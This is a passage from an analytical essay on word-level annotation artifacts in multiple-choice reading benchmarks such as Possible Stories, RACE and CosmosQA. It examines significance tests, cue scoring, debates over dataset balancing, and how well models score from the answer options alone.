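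### The design of Possible Stories

The passages come from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events. The first four sentences serve as the passage and the fifth as one of the answer options. In one story, Cindy plants vegetable seedlings and puts a short fence around them because she knows hungry groundhogs are nearby. In the original ending, the groundhogs climb over the fence and eat the seedlings.

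For Possible Stories, three or four crowdworkers each wrote two more endings for a story. The instructions encouraged them to be creative and use as many words as possible that were not in the passage. The researchers kept three of the resulting six to eight endings. Very similar endings would make it hard to write a question with only one right answer, and very different ones might let a program choose by similarity to the passage. After a trial with ten stories, they chose the second most diverse of six candidate sets.

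Two workers then wrote two questions each about the same four endings. Each worker could choose which endings to ask about, but their two questions had to have different answers. One question about Cindy is what is most likely to happen if there were other hungry animals, and the answer is that something other than ground animals keeps eating her vegetables. Another is what the most positive outcome for her crops would be, and the answer is a good harvest. Three more workers answered each question, and the researchers kept it only if the majority agreed with its writer. This removed 13.8% of the questions and left 4,533, on 1,313 stories.

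Nobody wrote any of the endings as a wrong answer, so a word can indicate a correct option only if the question writers choose endings with that word more often than endings without it.

### The counts

Ashida and Sugawara tested the training set of each benchmark at α = 0.01, with and without the Bonferroni correction. The last column shows 1% of the vocabulary. This is the number of false alarms to expect in each direction without the correction, if no word carried information and the test were accurate for every word.

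| Benchmark | Vocabulary size | Significant for correct / incorrect, uncorrected | Significant for correct / incorrect, corrected | 1% of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible Stories | 3,990 | 12 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 40 |
| RACE | 35,762 | 475 / 163 | 104 / 19 | 358 |
| QuAIL | 9,688 | 173 / 7 | 39 / 3 | 97 |
| CosmosQA | 15,472 | 421 / 33 | 84 / 6 | 155 |

The vocabulary sizes come from the paper's appendix. They match the legends in the plots, which show α divided by about 36,000 for RACE, 10,000 for QuAIL and 15,000 for CosmosQA. The different order in the plots' caption must therefore be a mistake.

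The earlier table of Bonferroni thresholds swaps the sizes for QuAIL and CosmosQA. The invented word needs 142 correct options at either size, so its result does not change. But the word with 60 correct options out of 400, which the exact test flagged among 9,688 words, would pass in QuAIL and fail in CosmosQA.

Ashida and Sugawara do not state their base rate, but it was almost certainly 0.25 for correct options and 0.75 for incorrect ones. Their plots have separate threshold curves for the two labels, which would coincide at a base rate of 0.5. A base rate of 0.5 would also have flagged thousands of uninformative words in RACE as signs of an incorrect option, but the test flagged 163.

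### Comparing the counts with chance

Without the correction, words linked to correct options make up 2.7% of the vocabulary in CosmosQA, 1.8% in QuAIL, 1.3% in RACE and less than a third of 1% in Possible Stories. Words linked to incorrect options make up less than 1% in all four datasets.

The 1% figure is too high for incorrect options, because a word needs at least 17 rows to reach significance in that direction, even if every row is an incorrect option. For correct options, the z-test flags words too easily. A word that occurs only twice is significant if both occurrences are in correct options. Testing every rare word this way should have produced far more than 12 significant words in Possible Stories by chance, so the researchers probably left rare words out. Their plots begin somewhere above ten occurrences, although the paper gives no minimum count.

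If so, fewer words were tested than the vocabulary contains, and chance would produce fewer false alarms than the last column shows. If only a third of RACE's vocabulary was common enough to test, for example, chance would account for about 119 of the 475 words instead of 358. The 12 words in Possible Stories could still all be false alarms, but we can't tell without knowing how many words were tested.

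The corrected counts are easier to interpret because, with accurate p-values, the chance of even one false alarm in a column would be at most 1%. Luck therefore cannot explain 104 words in RACE or 84 in CosmosQA. An exact test would probably remove some words close to the threshold, and resampling by passage might remove others. The lists for incorrect options are much shorter partly because the test detects such words less easily.

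### The words behind the counts

In CosmosQA and QuAIL, the words that signal incorrect options come mostly from stock phrases. CosmosQA has six such words that remain significant after correction, and five are almost certainly "none", "of", "the", "above" and "choice". The sixth may be "only", which the plot also labels. QuAIL has three, which matches the labelled words "not", "enough" and "information" from its fixed option. Counting significant words therefore overstates the number of separate cues, since a test-taker who avoids "None of the above choices" gains nothing from also avoiding "above".

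The plot's label "choice" for a phrase ending in "choices" also suggests that the researchers reduced words to their dictionary forms before counting, though they do not describe this step.

The words associated with correct options in CosmosQA are more varied. Ashida and Sugawara name "enjoy", "life" and the function word "or". The plot also labels "christianity", "medical" and "romantic", which look more like topics of particular blogs than habits of wording. "Denuclearization" in QuAIL is a clearer example of a topic word. A word that specific probably comes from one or two texts, but the z-test treats all the rows containing it as independent evidence.

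For RACE, the labelled words include "may", "might", "probably", "always" and "only". Guides for test writers warn about hedged and absolute wording of this kind. Other labelled words, such as "optimistic", "objective", "indifferent" and "doubtful", look like standard options for a question about an author's attitude. If many such questions use the same few adjectives and examiners favour some of them as answers, a student could learn the pattern too.

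The words in Possible Stories that passed only the uncorrected threshold include "admit", "fine" and "great". The plot also labels "happy" and "smile". Workers may have found it easier to write questions about endings with a clear emotional tone, for example by asking which outcome is the most positive. This is only a guess, since there are so few words and they passed only without the correction.

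### What shared endings do to the test

Each ending in Possible Stories is an option in every question about its story. If a story has four questions and each has a different answer, every ending is correct once and incorrect three times. Exactly 25% of any word's appearances in those endings are then in correct options, regardless of the writers' word habits.

Only 6.5% of the stories are balanced in this way, but the design limits the others too. Each worker's two questions have different answers, so no ending can be correct for more than two of the four questions, and a word that appears in only one ending of such a story can have a share of at most 50% there. The paper's breakdown of questions and answers per story gives a similar limit for the whole benchmark. Even a word that always appeared in its story's most frequently correct ending would have a share of about 50%, and a system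 given only the endings could not score higher than that. RACE's format sets no such limit, so a word there could have a share of 100%.

The design also changes how much variation chance produces. The table shows this for stories with four questions (59.3% of the total) and a word that appears in one of the four endings. The variances assume that each ending was equally likely to contain the word.

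| Different endings used as answers | Share of these stories | Possible number of correct rows | True variance | Variance assumed by the z-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.0% | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 58.5% | 0, 1 or 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 30.5% | 0 or 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The average true variance is 0.60. When stories with fewer questions are included, the variance is about 18% below what the z-test assumes, so a corrected z would be about a tenth larger. A word just under the corrected threshold might pass, but one with a z of 3 would still fail.

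In the same breakdown, both workers picked the same two endings in 30.5% of stories, compared with the 17% (one in six) expected if they had picked at random. Some endings evidently attracted questions from both workers, or produced questions that survived the checks more often. These popular endings may share some wording, which could act as a cue to the answer.

To find out whether they do, the analyst has to count endings instead of rows. The training part has 13,616 option rows but only 3,936 endings, four for each of 984 stories. A word with 400 rows would occur in about 116 endings. Questions about the same ending don't provide separate evidence of how workers respond to the word, because the workers may all have chosen that ending for another reason.

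### Comparing a small benchmark with large ones

RACE has more than 21 times as many questions as Possible Stories, and CosmosQA has nearly eight times as many. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of the options in both RACE and Possible Stories, and 30% of those options are correct in each benchmark. In the training part of Possible Stories, the word would appear in about 136 rows and have an expected z of 1.3. In the training part of RACE, which has roughly 350,000 rows, it would appear in about 3,500 and have an expected z of 6.8. The word would therefore pass the corrected test in RACE but fail even the uncorrected test in Possible Stories.

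The problem occurs in real data. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a random 24% of SNLI, even though that sample contained about 130,000 sentence pairs, nearly ten times the number of option rows in the training part of Possible Stories.

Gardner and colleagues had drawn the sample as a control to test whether "ambiguous" examples, on which a model's predictions vary during training, contain fewer artifacts than ordinary ones. They balanced the labels among the ambiguous examples, then compared them with this random sample of the same size. The ambiguous examples had many fewer significant words, a difference that the size of the sets could not explain.

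Ashida and Sugawara report no such control. The simplest would be to draw 984 passages at random from RACE and repeat the test. RACE has about 3.5 questions per passage, almost the same as Possible Stories, so the sample would contain about 3,440 questions. The analyst would repeat the draw and the test several hundred times, average the number of significant words, and do the same for QuAIL and CosmosQA with samples of about 3,400 questions.

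Even with equal numbers of questions, comparing the benchmarks would not be entirely fair, because their options differ in length. Options average about 15 words in Possible Stories, 8 in CosmosQA and 5 in RACE. A RACE sample with the same number of questions as Possible Stories would contain only a third as much option text, so most words would have fewer rows and less chance of reaching significance. Comparing the share of words that reach significance among those with similar numbers of rows, say 100 to 200, would avoid this problem. The analyst would also need to use the same tokenizer, minimum count and significance threshold for all the benchmarks, and to allow for the repeated endings in Possible Stories.

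Some differences would remain under any such control. In a sample of 3,404 CosmosQA questions, "None of the above" would have a z of about −18, and QuAIL's fixed option would have about −19. It is less certain that ordinary words would still pass. A word in RACE would need a z of about 23 in the full training part to be expected to pass in a sample of that size. For a word that occurs in 1% of the options, about 42% of the options containing it would have to be correct. Ashida and Sugawara do not publish the z-values needed to tell how many of the 104 words reach that level.

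Size does not explain the difference between RACE and CosmosQA either. CosmosQA has almost as many significant words as RACE with little more than a third as many questions, so its cues are probably stronger or more common.

Ashida and Sugawara conclude that Possible Stories "does not suffer from token-level annotation artifacts". The benchmark is too small for the zero in the table to support this. Their more cautious claim that the options contain minimal artifacts is better supported. It fits the 50% limit built into the design, and a model trained on the endings alone scored only 29.1%.

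### Scoring cues by strength

Huang and Zhu compared benchmarks with a measure that does not automatically grow with the amount of data. Their program, ICQ (short for "I-See-Cue"), gives each word or other feature a *cueness score*. It collects the training rows that contain the feature and measures how unevenly the labels are divided among them:

mse = (1/L) × Σ (sᵢ − 1/L)²

L is the number of labels and sᵢ is the share of the rows with label i. With two labels, the result is 0 for an even split and 0.25 if all the rows have the same label. The program then compares the training rows with the test rows that contain the feature:

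cueness = mse / exp(JSD)

JSD is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical, so a mismatch lowers the score. These were the highest scores, in percent, for RACE and for ReClor, a benchmark of logical-reasoning questions from admission tests for law and business schools:

| RACE word | Cueness | ReClor word | Cueness |
|---|---|---|---|
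| above | 13.74 | over | 2.07 |
| b | 12.84 | result | 1.97 |
| c | 11.83 | explanation | 1.81 |
| probably | 6.77 | proportion | 1.68 |
| may | 4.20 | produce | 1.40 |

All five RACE words are also labelled in Ashida and Sugawara's plot, which uses a different method. "Above" probably comes from options such as "all of the above", and "b" and "c" probably come from options that refer to other options by letter. The score does not show whether a word is associated with correct or incorrect options, because squaring removes the sign.

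The formula gives a score of 0 to a word that appears equally often in correct and incorrect rows. With four options per question, however, an uninformative word is correct 25% of the time and would score (0.25 − 0.5)², or 6.25%. The invented word, at 35%, would score only 2.25% and look less like a cue. Huang and Zhu must have balanced the labels in a way they do not describe, because otherwise ordinary words in ReClor would have scored far above the published maximum of 2.07%. If they gave correct and incorrect rows equal total weight, the invented word would score about 1.4% and an uninformative word would score 0.

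With balanced labels, a score of 13.74% means that at least 87% of the rows containing "above" have the same label. For "over" in ReClor, a score of 2.07% corresponds to about 64% if the training and test parts agree. More careful question writing is a plausible reason for ReClor's lower scores, because most of ReClor comes from professional examinations. Its smaller size (6,138 questions) cannot explain them, because these shares vary more when there are fewer rows, which tends to raise the highest scores.

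*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier word count that is only weak evidence against this. It ranks tokens that occurred at least 20 times in the training set by how often the options containing them were correct. "Motive" came first with 65.2%, followed by the word piece "ce" with 62.5% and "thereby" with 56.0%. But all ten tokens in the list occurred between 21 and 25 times, just above the minimum, where chance produces the most extreme percentages. "Motive" was correct in 15 of 23 cases, which has an exact p-value of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. That would pass a Bonferroni correction at α = 0.01 for at most 183 tokens, and a benchmark of this size has far more tokens with at least 20 occurrences. "Motive" may be missing from Huang and Zhu's list because it was too rare in the test set.

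Huang and Zhu also tested whether models use the cues. Their *accuracy test* subtracts a model's accuracy on test items without a cue from its accuracy on items with it, and they interpret a positive difference as a sign that the model exploits the cue. In their *distribution test*, they duplicate test items until the labels are balanced and check whether the model still favours the label the cue suggests.

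These tests provide little evidence about RACE because the models had barely learned the task. BERT scored 29.0% and RoBERTa 29.7%, where guessing gives 25%. Ashida and Sugawara's model, DeBERTa, reached 87.9%. For "above", the accuracy difference was −0.2 points for BERT and −1.9 for RoBERTa, which could mean that they didn't use the cue or that their training had failed. The difference was +8.7 points for FastText but −8.4 for ESIM, the two simpler models. Questions with "all of the above" may also be harder or easier than others for reasons unrelated to the cue.

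### Later benchmarks and machine-written options

*Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) applied the idea of shared options to ReClor. Crowdworkers explained why each of a question's four options was right or wrong, and these explanations became the options for up to four new questions. Each new question asks for the reason behind a different option, so each explanation is normally correct only once. When all four questions pass the checks and keep their original answers, exactly 25% of the options containing any given word are correct.

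The exception is "None of the above choices", which replaced some unsuitable explanations. It appears in 1,102 of the 3,003 new questions and is correct in 222 of those (20%), compared with about 9% in CosmosQA. Its z-score of −3.7 is not significant after correcting for the benchmark's 9,849 option words.

There appears to be no published token test of a machine-written reading benchmark from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from natural language inference. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* used a chi-squared test to pick the most informative words in sentences written by language models, then trained simple classifiers on 1 to 50 of them. These classifiers did much better on the machine-written sentences than on SNLI's human-written ones.

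*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) adds that classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI. The models' sentences evidently share some cues, so using several models to write a benchmark may not cancel them out. One shared cue was "There" at the start of true sentences, which the models may have copied from examples in their prompts. In SNLI, "there" is a weaker cue for true sentences.

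Reading questions could have a different problem if a person wrote the correct option and a machine wrote the others. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) examined GooseReason-0.7M, a collection of training questions with this structure. Its makers removed a piece of real text, kept it as the correct answer and had a language model write the wrong ones. A classifier that used only five surface statistics of each option, and not its meaning, reached an AUROC of 0.562 on 315,499 options. It therefore ranked a random correct option above a random incorrect one 56.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

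For computer code the figure was 41.6%, below chance, because the wrong options were copies of the right one with one operator changed. The low overall figure doesn't rule out word cues, since such statistics can miss a particular word that the language model overuses.

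## Whether every word-label association is a flaw

Ashida and Sugawara treat every word that passes the corrected test as an annotation artifact. This follows from the competency assumption, which Gardner and colleagues use as a null hypothesis and also defend as a requirement for any test of language understanding. Other researchers have disputed the assumption.

### The case for the assumption

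The argument has four steps:

1. Context can reverse what any word contributes, as negation or sarcasm does with "amazing" in a film review.
2. The meaning of a text therefore depends on how its words combine, and a competent reader never settles on an answer because of one word.
3. A test of understanding should reward only systems that combine the words. If one word predicts the answer, a system can score points without doing so.
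4. In such a test, no single word should carry information about the answer.

Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a good sign of praise in real reviews. A company that wants to sort its reviews should use it. But they call the same word a "red herring" for someone testing whether a system understands how people express opinions.

The assumption is weakest in its claim that single words should carry no information about the label. A reader who never decides on one word alone can still treat it as evidence. Context can reverse the meaning of "amazing" but usually doesn't, so an ordinary collection of reviews will violate the assumption even if nobody wrote carelessly. The assumption is therefore easier to defend as a rule for building tests than as a description of language, and Gardner and colleagues use it as both.

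They also allow for exceptions. The pair "have" and "of" stands out in their plot for the problem of deciding which word a phrase belongs to, but they do not consider it an artifact. A phrase beginning with "of" can belong to the verb "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions, so English grammar almost settles the answer for this pair. They admit that how they define a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

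### Predicting a label without affecting it

In most sciences, a spurious correlation is one without a direct causal link. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the amount of light at night. Both depend on the moon, so they vary together, but changing the tide would not change the light. Such a correlation can still be reliable enough to use for prediction.

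Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, applied this causal sense of "spurious" to words. He imagined short reviews made of a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, such as "the pizza was amazing". Suppose the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. The four kinds of review then have these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
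| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The number α measures how strongly the food in a review is associated with the opinion. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2, or 70% when α = 0.4. The word "pizza" therefore predicts a positive label, even though replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" would not change the label.

Eisenstein calls this property *counterfactual invariance*. The term comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which used it for a model whose predictions stay the same when an irrelevant part of the text changes. Eisenstein agrees that associations like the one with "pizza" are worth removing, because other reviewers may prefer sushi.

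The reverse can also happen. Suppose these four reviews are equally common:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | positive |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | negative |
| The pizza was disappointing | negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | positive |

Combining "was" or "wasn't" with "delicious" or "disappointing" gives four reviews, and each of these words appears in one positive review and one negative one. A token test would therefore find no association between any single word and the label, even though swapping "was" for "wasn't", or "delicious" for "disappointing", always reverses the label.

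The balance in this table is also unrealistic, because half of the reviews contain a negation. If only 10% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones contained a negation, 90% of the reviews with "delicious" would be positive. This would happen because people who like their food usually say so directly, not because anyone was careless or prejudiced. Eisenstein therefore rejects the idea that such associations always come from bias. A larger grammar would need more of these exact balances, so data in which every word is uninformative would be extremely rare.

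He concludes that an association between a word and a label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. The counts can look the same for a word like "pizza" and a word like "delicious", so telling them apart requires knowing what the words mean and how people produced the text. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the decision to the analyst. For example, whether a system may use a film's genre to predict its rating depends on what the prediction is for.

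Eisenstein's examples refute the claim that every association is spurious in this causal sense, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about tests. When only 10% of reviews contain a negation, a program that looks only at the adjective gets 90% right without understanding "wasn't". Its score would be poor evidence that it understands negation, even though the association between "delicious" and praise is genuine.

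### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

"Delicious" affects the sentiment of a review but does not settle it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe this with two probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the word with another that fits the sentence.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question.

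The name "Spielberg" in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because another director's name would leave the opinion unchanged. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient. If one sentence says that a sum grows over time and another says that it will not grow, deleting "not" removes the contradiction. But adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence often doesn't create one.

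Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. Both "Spielberg" and "not" are spurious by this definition, but a system should ignore only the name. It must consider "not" along with the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict for language, where context can modify the effect of any word. Gardner and colleagues start from the same observation, but Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model's prediction *should* depend on a necessary word, and that the model is at fault when it ignores everything else.

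In one experiment, researchers trained a model on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and then erased information about one feature from its internal representations. Erasing a planted pair of exclamation marks hardly affected accuracy. Erasing how much the two sentences' words overlapped, which is often necessary for the right label, greatly reduced accuracy on the worst-affected examples. The model needed that information to do the task, but this does not mean that a test should let word overlap predict the label by itself.

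A word can also have both kinds of association. "Not" creates contradictions, and crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction also tend to use it. When the token test flags a word, an analyst may therefore need to find out how much of the excess comes from the word's meaning and how much from writing habits. Joshi and colleagues suggest having a language model replace the word and asking people to label the altered text. This takes a lot of work because a person has to read every altered example.

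### Balancing too little and balancing too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, raise a different objection. They doubt that making single words uninformative would achieve its purpose, and they use a training set of four short reviews to show why:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
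| not bad | positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so the set satisfies the competency assumption. But a system can still label all four examples correctly by memorising the word pairs, without learning what "not" means. It would then mislabel "not very good", which contains the pair "very good", and could only guess the label of "good" alone.

A benchmark without significant words can still contain shortcuts made of several words, which is why *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) trains simple classifiers on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. This objection does not refute Gardner and colleagues, who acknowledge that a test builder may want to control for more complex features too, but it does mean that satisfying their assumption is not enough.

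The obvious next step would be to balance pairs as well. Schwartz and Stanovsky show where this leads with a rule about two digits, in which the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same:

| Digits | Original label | Label in the added copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original set, neither digit alone predicts the label, but the pair does, so a system can learn the rule. Adding a copy of each pair with the opposite label makes the pairs uninformative too, which leaves nothing to learn. The same happens in language if someone balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing could remove all the shortcuts and still leave something to learn.

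This argues strongly against balancing everything, but only weakly against balancing single words. Both toy sets are balanced for single features and still contain a rule that a system could learn.

### Default assumptions in training and in tests

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. Speakers leave much of the context unstated, so listeners need default assumptions to understand them. When people are asked who the president of the United States is, they name the current one, although the right answer would be different in a conversation about 2019 or a television series. People also assume that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model would not learn that assumption from data in which gifts please people only half the time.

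Their argument is about training data, and they recommend building large *test* sets instead of large training sets. A model does not need to learn from a test set, so removing a default from one does not affect what the model learns. In a reading test, the passage also supplies context that may override the default. If Maria hates the gift in the story, the right answer is that she is disappointed. If every recipient in the test likes the gift, a system can answer correctly from the default alone, and the test cannot distinguish it from a system that uses the story.

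The argument still has some force for tests of common sense. In the CosmosQA question about the blogger who needs help getting dressed, the default explanation, a disability, is also the correct one, and CosmosQA is meant partly to measure knowledge of such defaults. A test with only questions where the default fails would instead measure how well a system handles exceptions. Including both kinds of question would show whether a system knows the default and notices when the passage overrides it.

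Gardner and colleagues want data that fit their assumption "both to evaluate systems and (presumably) to train them". The case for such data is much stronger for evaluation than for training, but benchmark builders often cannot treat training and test data separately, because they usually collect all the questions in the same way and split them afterwards.

### "None of the above"

The words in CosmosQA's "None of the above" are significantly associated with wrong answers because the phrase is correct in only about 9% of the questions where it appears. Its meaning may make it a poor answer, or the 9% may only reflect how often Huang and colleagues used it to replace a right option rather than a wrong one.

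An analyst can separate the explanations by checking whether the share of the phrase's appearances in which it is correct changes with the insertion rule. If Huang and colleagues had put the phrase in place of a wrong option only three times as often as in place of the right one, it would have been correct 25% of the time, though its meaning would have been the same. In the logical-reasoning benchmark by Kawabata and Sugawara, which used the phrase under a different rule, it is correct 20% of the time. The share probably varies even within CosmosQA, where the phrase is the right answer to 5.9% of the training questions and 8.4% of the test questions. If Huang and colleagues inserted it as a wrong option equally often in both parts, it is correct in about 8% of its appearances in training and 12% in the test.

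A causal test, which changes an option and checks whether its label changes, would be misleading for "None of the above". Where that phrase is correct, replacing it with a specific statement would usually make the option wrong, so the phrase has a high probability of necessity. But the test only shows whether an option's content matters in a given question. The phrase is wrong so often elsewhere because of how the researchers assembled the questions.

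The phrase "none of the above" need not be a flaw. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* reports that most assessment researchers advise against it, but also describes a study of 20 college-level tests in which questions with the phrase were only slightly harder than others and about equally good at separating strong students from weak ones. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) include avoiding the phrase among the 19 writing rules used in *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, but note that the rule may not apply when a benchmark tests whether a system can decline to choose any of the answers offered.

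### "May" and other hedged words

If "may" appears more often in correct options than in wrong ones, careless writing is one possible reason. Another is that weak claims are true in more situations than strong ones. "The bridge may close" fits a passage that announces the closure and also one that leaves the matter open, whereas "the bridge will close" fits only the first. Similarly, *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* says that students prefer "usually" and "frequently" to "always" and "never" because they know that nothing in medicine is absolute.

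The other explanation is that writers may, out of habit, hedge a correct answer so that nobody can dispute it and take less care with the wrong ones. Hedges do not have to go with true statements. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a paper on truthfulness benchmarks, gives rewriting instructions that require exactly one hedge in each false statement and none in each true one. Under that rule, "typically" and "likely" become signs of a false answer.

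In a four-option test, weak claims can be overrepresented among right answers only because of how wrong options are chosen. A writer who adds "may" to a wrong option risks creating a second right answer, so the writer or a checker has to discard it. Veitch and colleagues call this *selection*, meaning that whether an example enters the data depends on both its label and the feature in question. The calculation is the same as in Gardner and colleagues' model of a biased writer, except that the writer here has a good reason to discard the option.

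An experiment can therefore separate the two explanations. The analyst adds "may" to a sample of wrong options that have no hedge, then asks people who have read the passage whether each option has become a defensible answer. Suppose the invented word is a hedge, 35% of the options containing it are correct, and writers would otherwise hedge right and wrong options equally often. Discarding about 38% of the wrong options that contain the word would produce that 35% share. If the readers accept about 38% of the altered options, the weakness of the claims is enough to explain the whole excess over 25%. If they accept only 5%, discarding that proportion would raise the share from 25% to just 26%, and most of the excess would have to come from something else, such as habit.

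Adding a content word such as "enjoy" in CosmosQA to other options would often make no sense. The word might appear more often in correct options because workers liked to use it in right answers, or because bloggers mostly write about things they enjoy. The workers knew whether they were writing a right or a wrong answer, so the label may have influenced their choice of words. Eisenstein mentions that labels can influence text but does not analyse it. An analyst could remove that influence by asking new workers to write statements about the blogs, without asking for true or false ones, and having other readers judge whether they are true. If statements with "enjoy" were still true more often than the rest, the association would more likely come from the blogs than from the workers' habits.

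A word can weaken a test even when its link to the right answer has an innocent explanation. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists absolute terms among the flaws that make questions easier than intended, although students can exploit them because absolute statements usually are false. A system that prefers hedged options gains just as much whether the pattern comes from the writers' habits or from weak claims being easier to satisfy. The explanation matters more on other tests, where the habit may disappear but weak claims will still be easier to satisfy.

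## Whether models can answer, and do answer, from the options alone

A word can be linked with correct options, for whatever reason, without any system ever having gained from it. Three claims need separate evidence:

- The benchmark contains a cue. Word counts can show this.
- A model could score with the cues. To show this, a model has to beat guessing when it sees only the options.
- A model does use the cues. Its answers have to depend on them even when it also sees the passage and the question.

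Choosing every option that contains the invented word would raise a score by only 0.4 percentage points. We also can't tell from the word's counts whether a model given the full question would change its answer if someone replaced the word.

### Word counts and options-only scores

In 2018, Kaushik and Lipton's *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* found that models given only the question or only the passage often did surprisingly well on older datasets. Ashida and Sugawara also tested models on partial input, using the same four benchmarks as in their token test. They trained DeBERTa-large, a language model from 2021, separately on each kind of input and scored it on questions it had not seen. The second column gives the number of words that passed the corrected token test.

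| Benchmark | Significant words (correct / incorrect) | Options only | Options and passage | Options and question | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible Stories | 0 / 0 | 29.1% | 33.4% | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| QuAIL | 39 / 3 | 39.6% | 58.3% | 51.8% | 81.7% |
| RACE | 104 / 19 | 46.6% | 69.8% | 60.1% | 87.9% |
| CosmosQA | 84 / 6 | 57.2% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 87.8% |

RACE has more significant words than CosmosQA but a lower options-only score. The count weights every word equally, however many questions it helps answer, and RACE's larger size makes weak cues easier to detect. Even in CosmosQA, avoiding "None of the above" adds only about 3.8 points, an eighth of the model's 32-point lead over guessing. The rest must come from other words, combinations of words, or options that sound more plausible than the others. In QuAIL, avoiding the fixed option adds about 5 points, a third of the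 model's lead.

Possible Stories has no significant words, but the model still answered about 195 of the 671 test questions correctly (29%), where guessing would give 168 (25%). Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time, so the model had probably learned something from the endings. Many mild preferences could together have raised the score, even if each was too weak for the token test to detect in such a small benchmark. The score is still low, even considering that the shared endings limit any options-only score to about 50%.

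More surprisingly, the model scored 86.4% on Possible Stories without the passage. Adding the passage raised its score by only 2.1 points, or about 14 questions. A token test uses only the options, so it cannot detect when the question and options together give away the answer. For example, if the question asks for the most positive outcome for Cindy's crops and one ending mentions a good harvest, a reader can choose that ending without the story.

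Models did not need training on the benchmark to answer without the passage. A DeBERTa model trained only on RACE scored 60.2% on Possible Stories with the full input and 58.1% without the passage, but 21.8% without the question. A simple program that picks the ending closest in meaning to the rest of the input did better without the passage (47.1%) than with it (37.3%). One crowdworker complained that it was practically impossible to write questions nobody could answer without the passage, unless small children were to answer them. Ashida and Sugawara acknowledge that the questions and options together may contain clues. So the options can be almost free of cues while models can still answer many of the questions without reading the stories.

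### Whether the skill carries over to another benchmark

Habits learned from one group of question writers should not help a model on questions by other people, but general knowledge should. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) makes this comparison by training ELECTRA, another language model, on partial input from one benchmark and testing it on others. The benchmarks include RACE++, an extended version of RACE.

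| Trained on | Input | Score on RACE++ | Score on CosmosQA | Score on ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | options only | 41.8% | 21.4% | 34.0% |
| RACE++ | options and question | 57.3% | 54.0% | 34.8% |
| CosmosQA | options only | 30.0% | 57.4% | 25.2% |
| CosmosQA | options and question | 38.7% | 68.5% | 27.8% |
| ReClor | options only | 26.1% | 18.3% | 49.0% |
| ReClor | options and question | 31.3% | 33.1% | 51.8% |

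A model trained on RACE++ options alone did worse than guessing on CosmosQA. One likely reason is that RACE-trained models tend to choose options like "all the above", as Lin and colleagues found, while CosmosQA's "None of the above" is usually wrong. When the model was trained on RACE++ questions and options together, it scored 54.0% on CosmosQA. The skill of answering from options alone therefore seems mostly specific to each benchmark, while answering from the question and options draws on knowledge that is useful elsewhere. However, options-only training on RACE++ did help somewhat on ReClor.

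ReClor is another case where word counts and options-only scores don't match. Huang and Zhu found much weaker single-word cues in ReClor than in RACE, but ELECTRA scored higher from the options alone on ReClor (49.0%) than on RACE++ (41.8%). It was probably using cues spread over many words, or differences between the options.

In two studies, ELECTRA and DeBERTa scored almost the same on CosmosQA when given only the options. When given the options and the passage, ELECTRA scored 79.0% and DeBERTa 59.4%. The other CosmosQA scores are within four points of each other, so DeBERTa's low score may come from a bad training run. That score is poor evidence that CosmosQA's passages add little to its options.

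The same paper measured how certain a model was about each RACE++ question without the passage, then had three graduate students answer a sample of the questions, also without the passage. The students were right on 92% of the 100 questions where the model was most certain and on 32% of the 100 where it was least certain. An educated reader could therefore also do much of what the model did without the passage.

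### Evidence that trained models used the words

The scores above show how well a model can do when it sees only the options. Two studies, from when researchers trained a separate model for each benchmark, tested whether models had actually learned to rely on words that give away the answer.

Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single words as input. Words that the training data linked with a label shifted the models' predictions towards that label by 2.2 to 14.7 percentage points, which shows that the models had learned the associations. But a single word is an unusual input, and the same word may have much less influence in a complete text.

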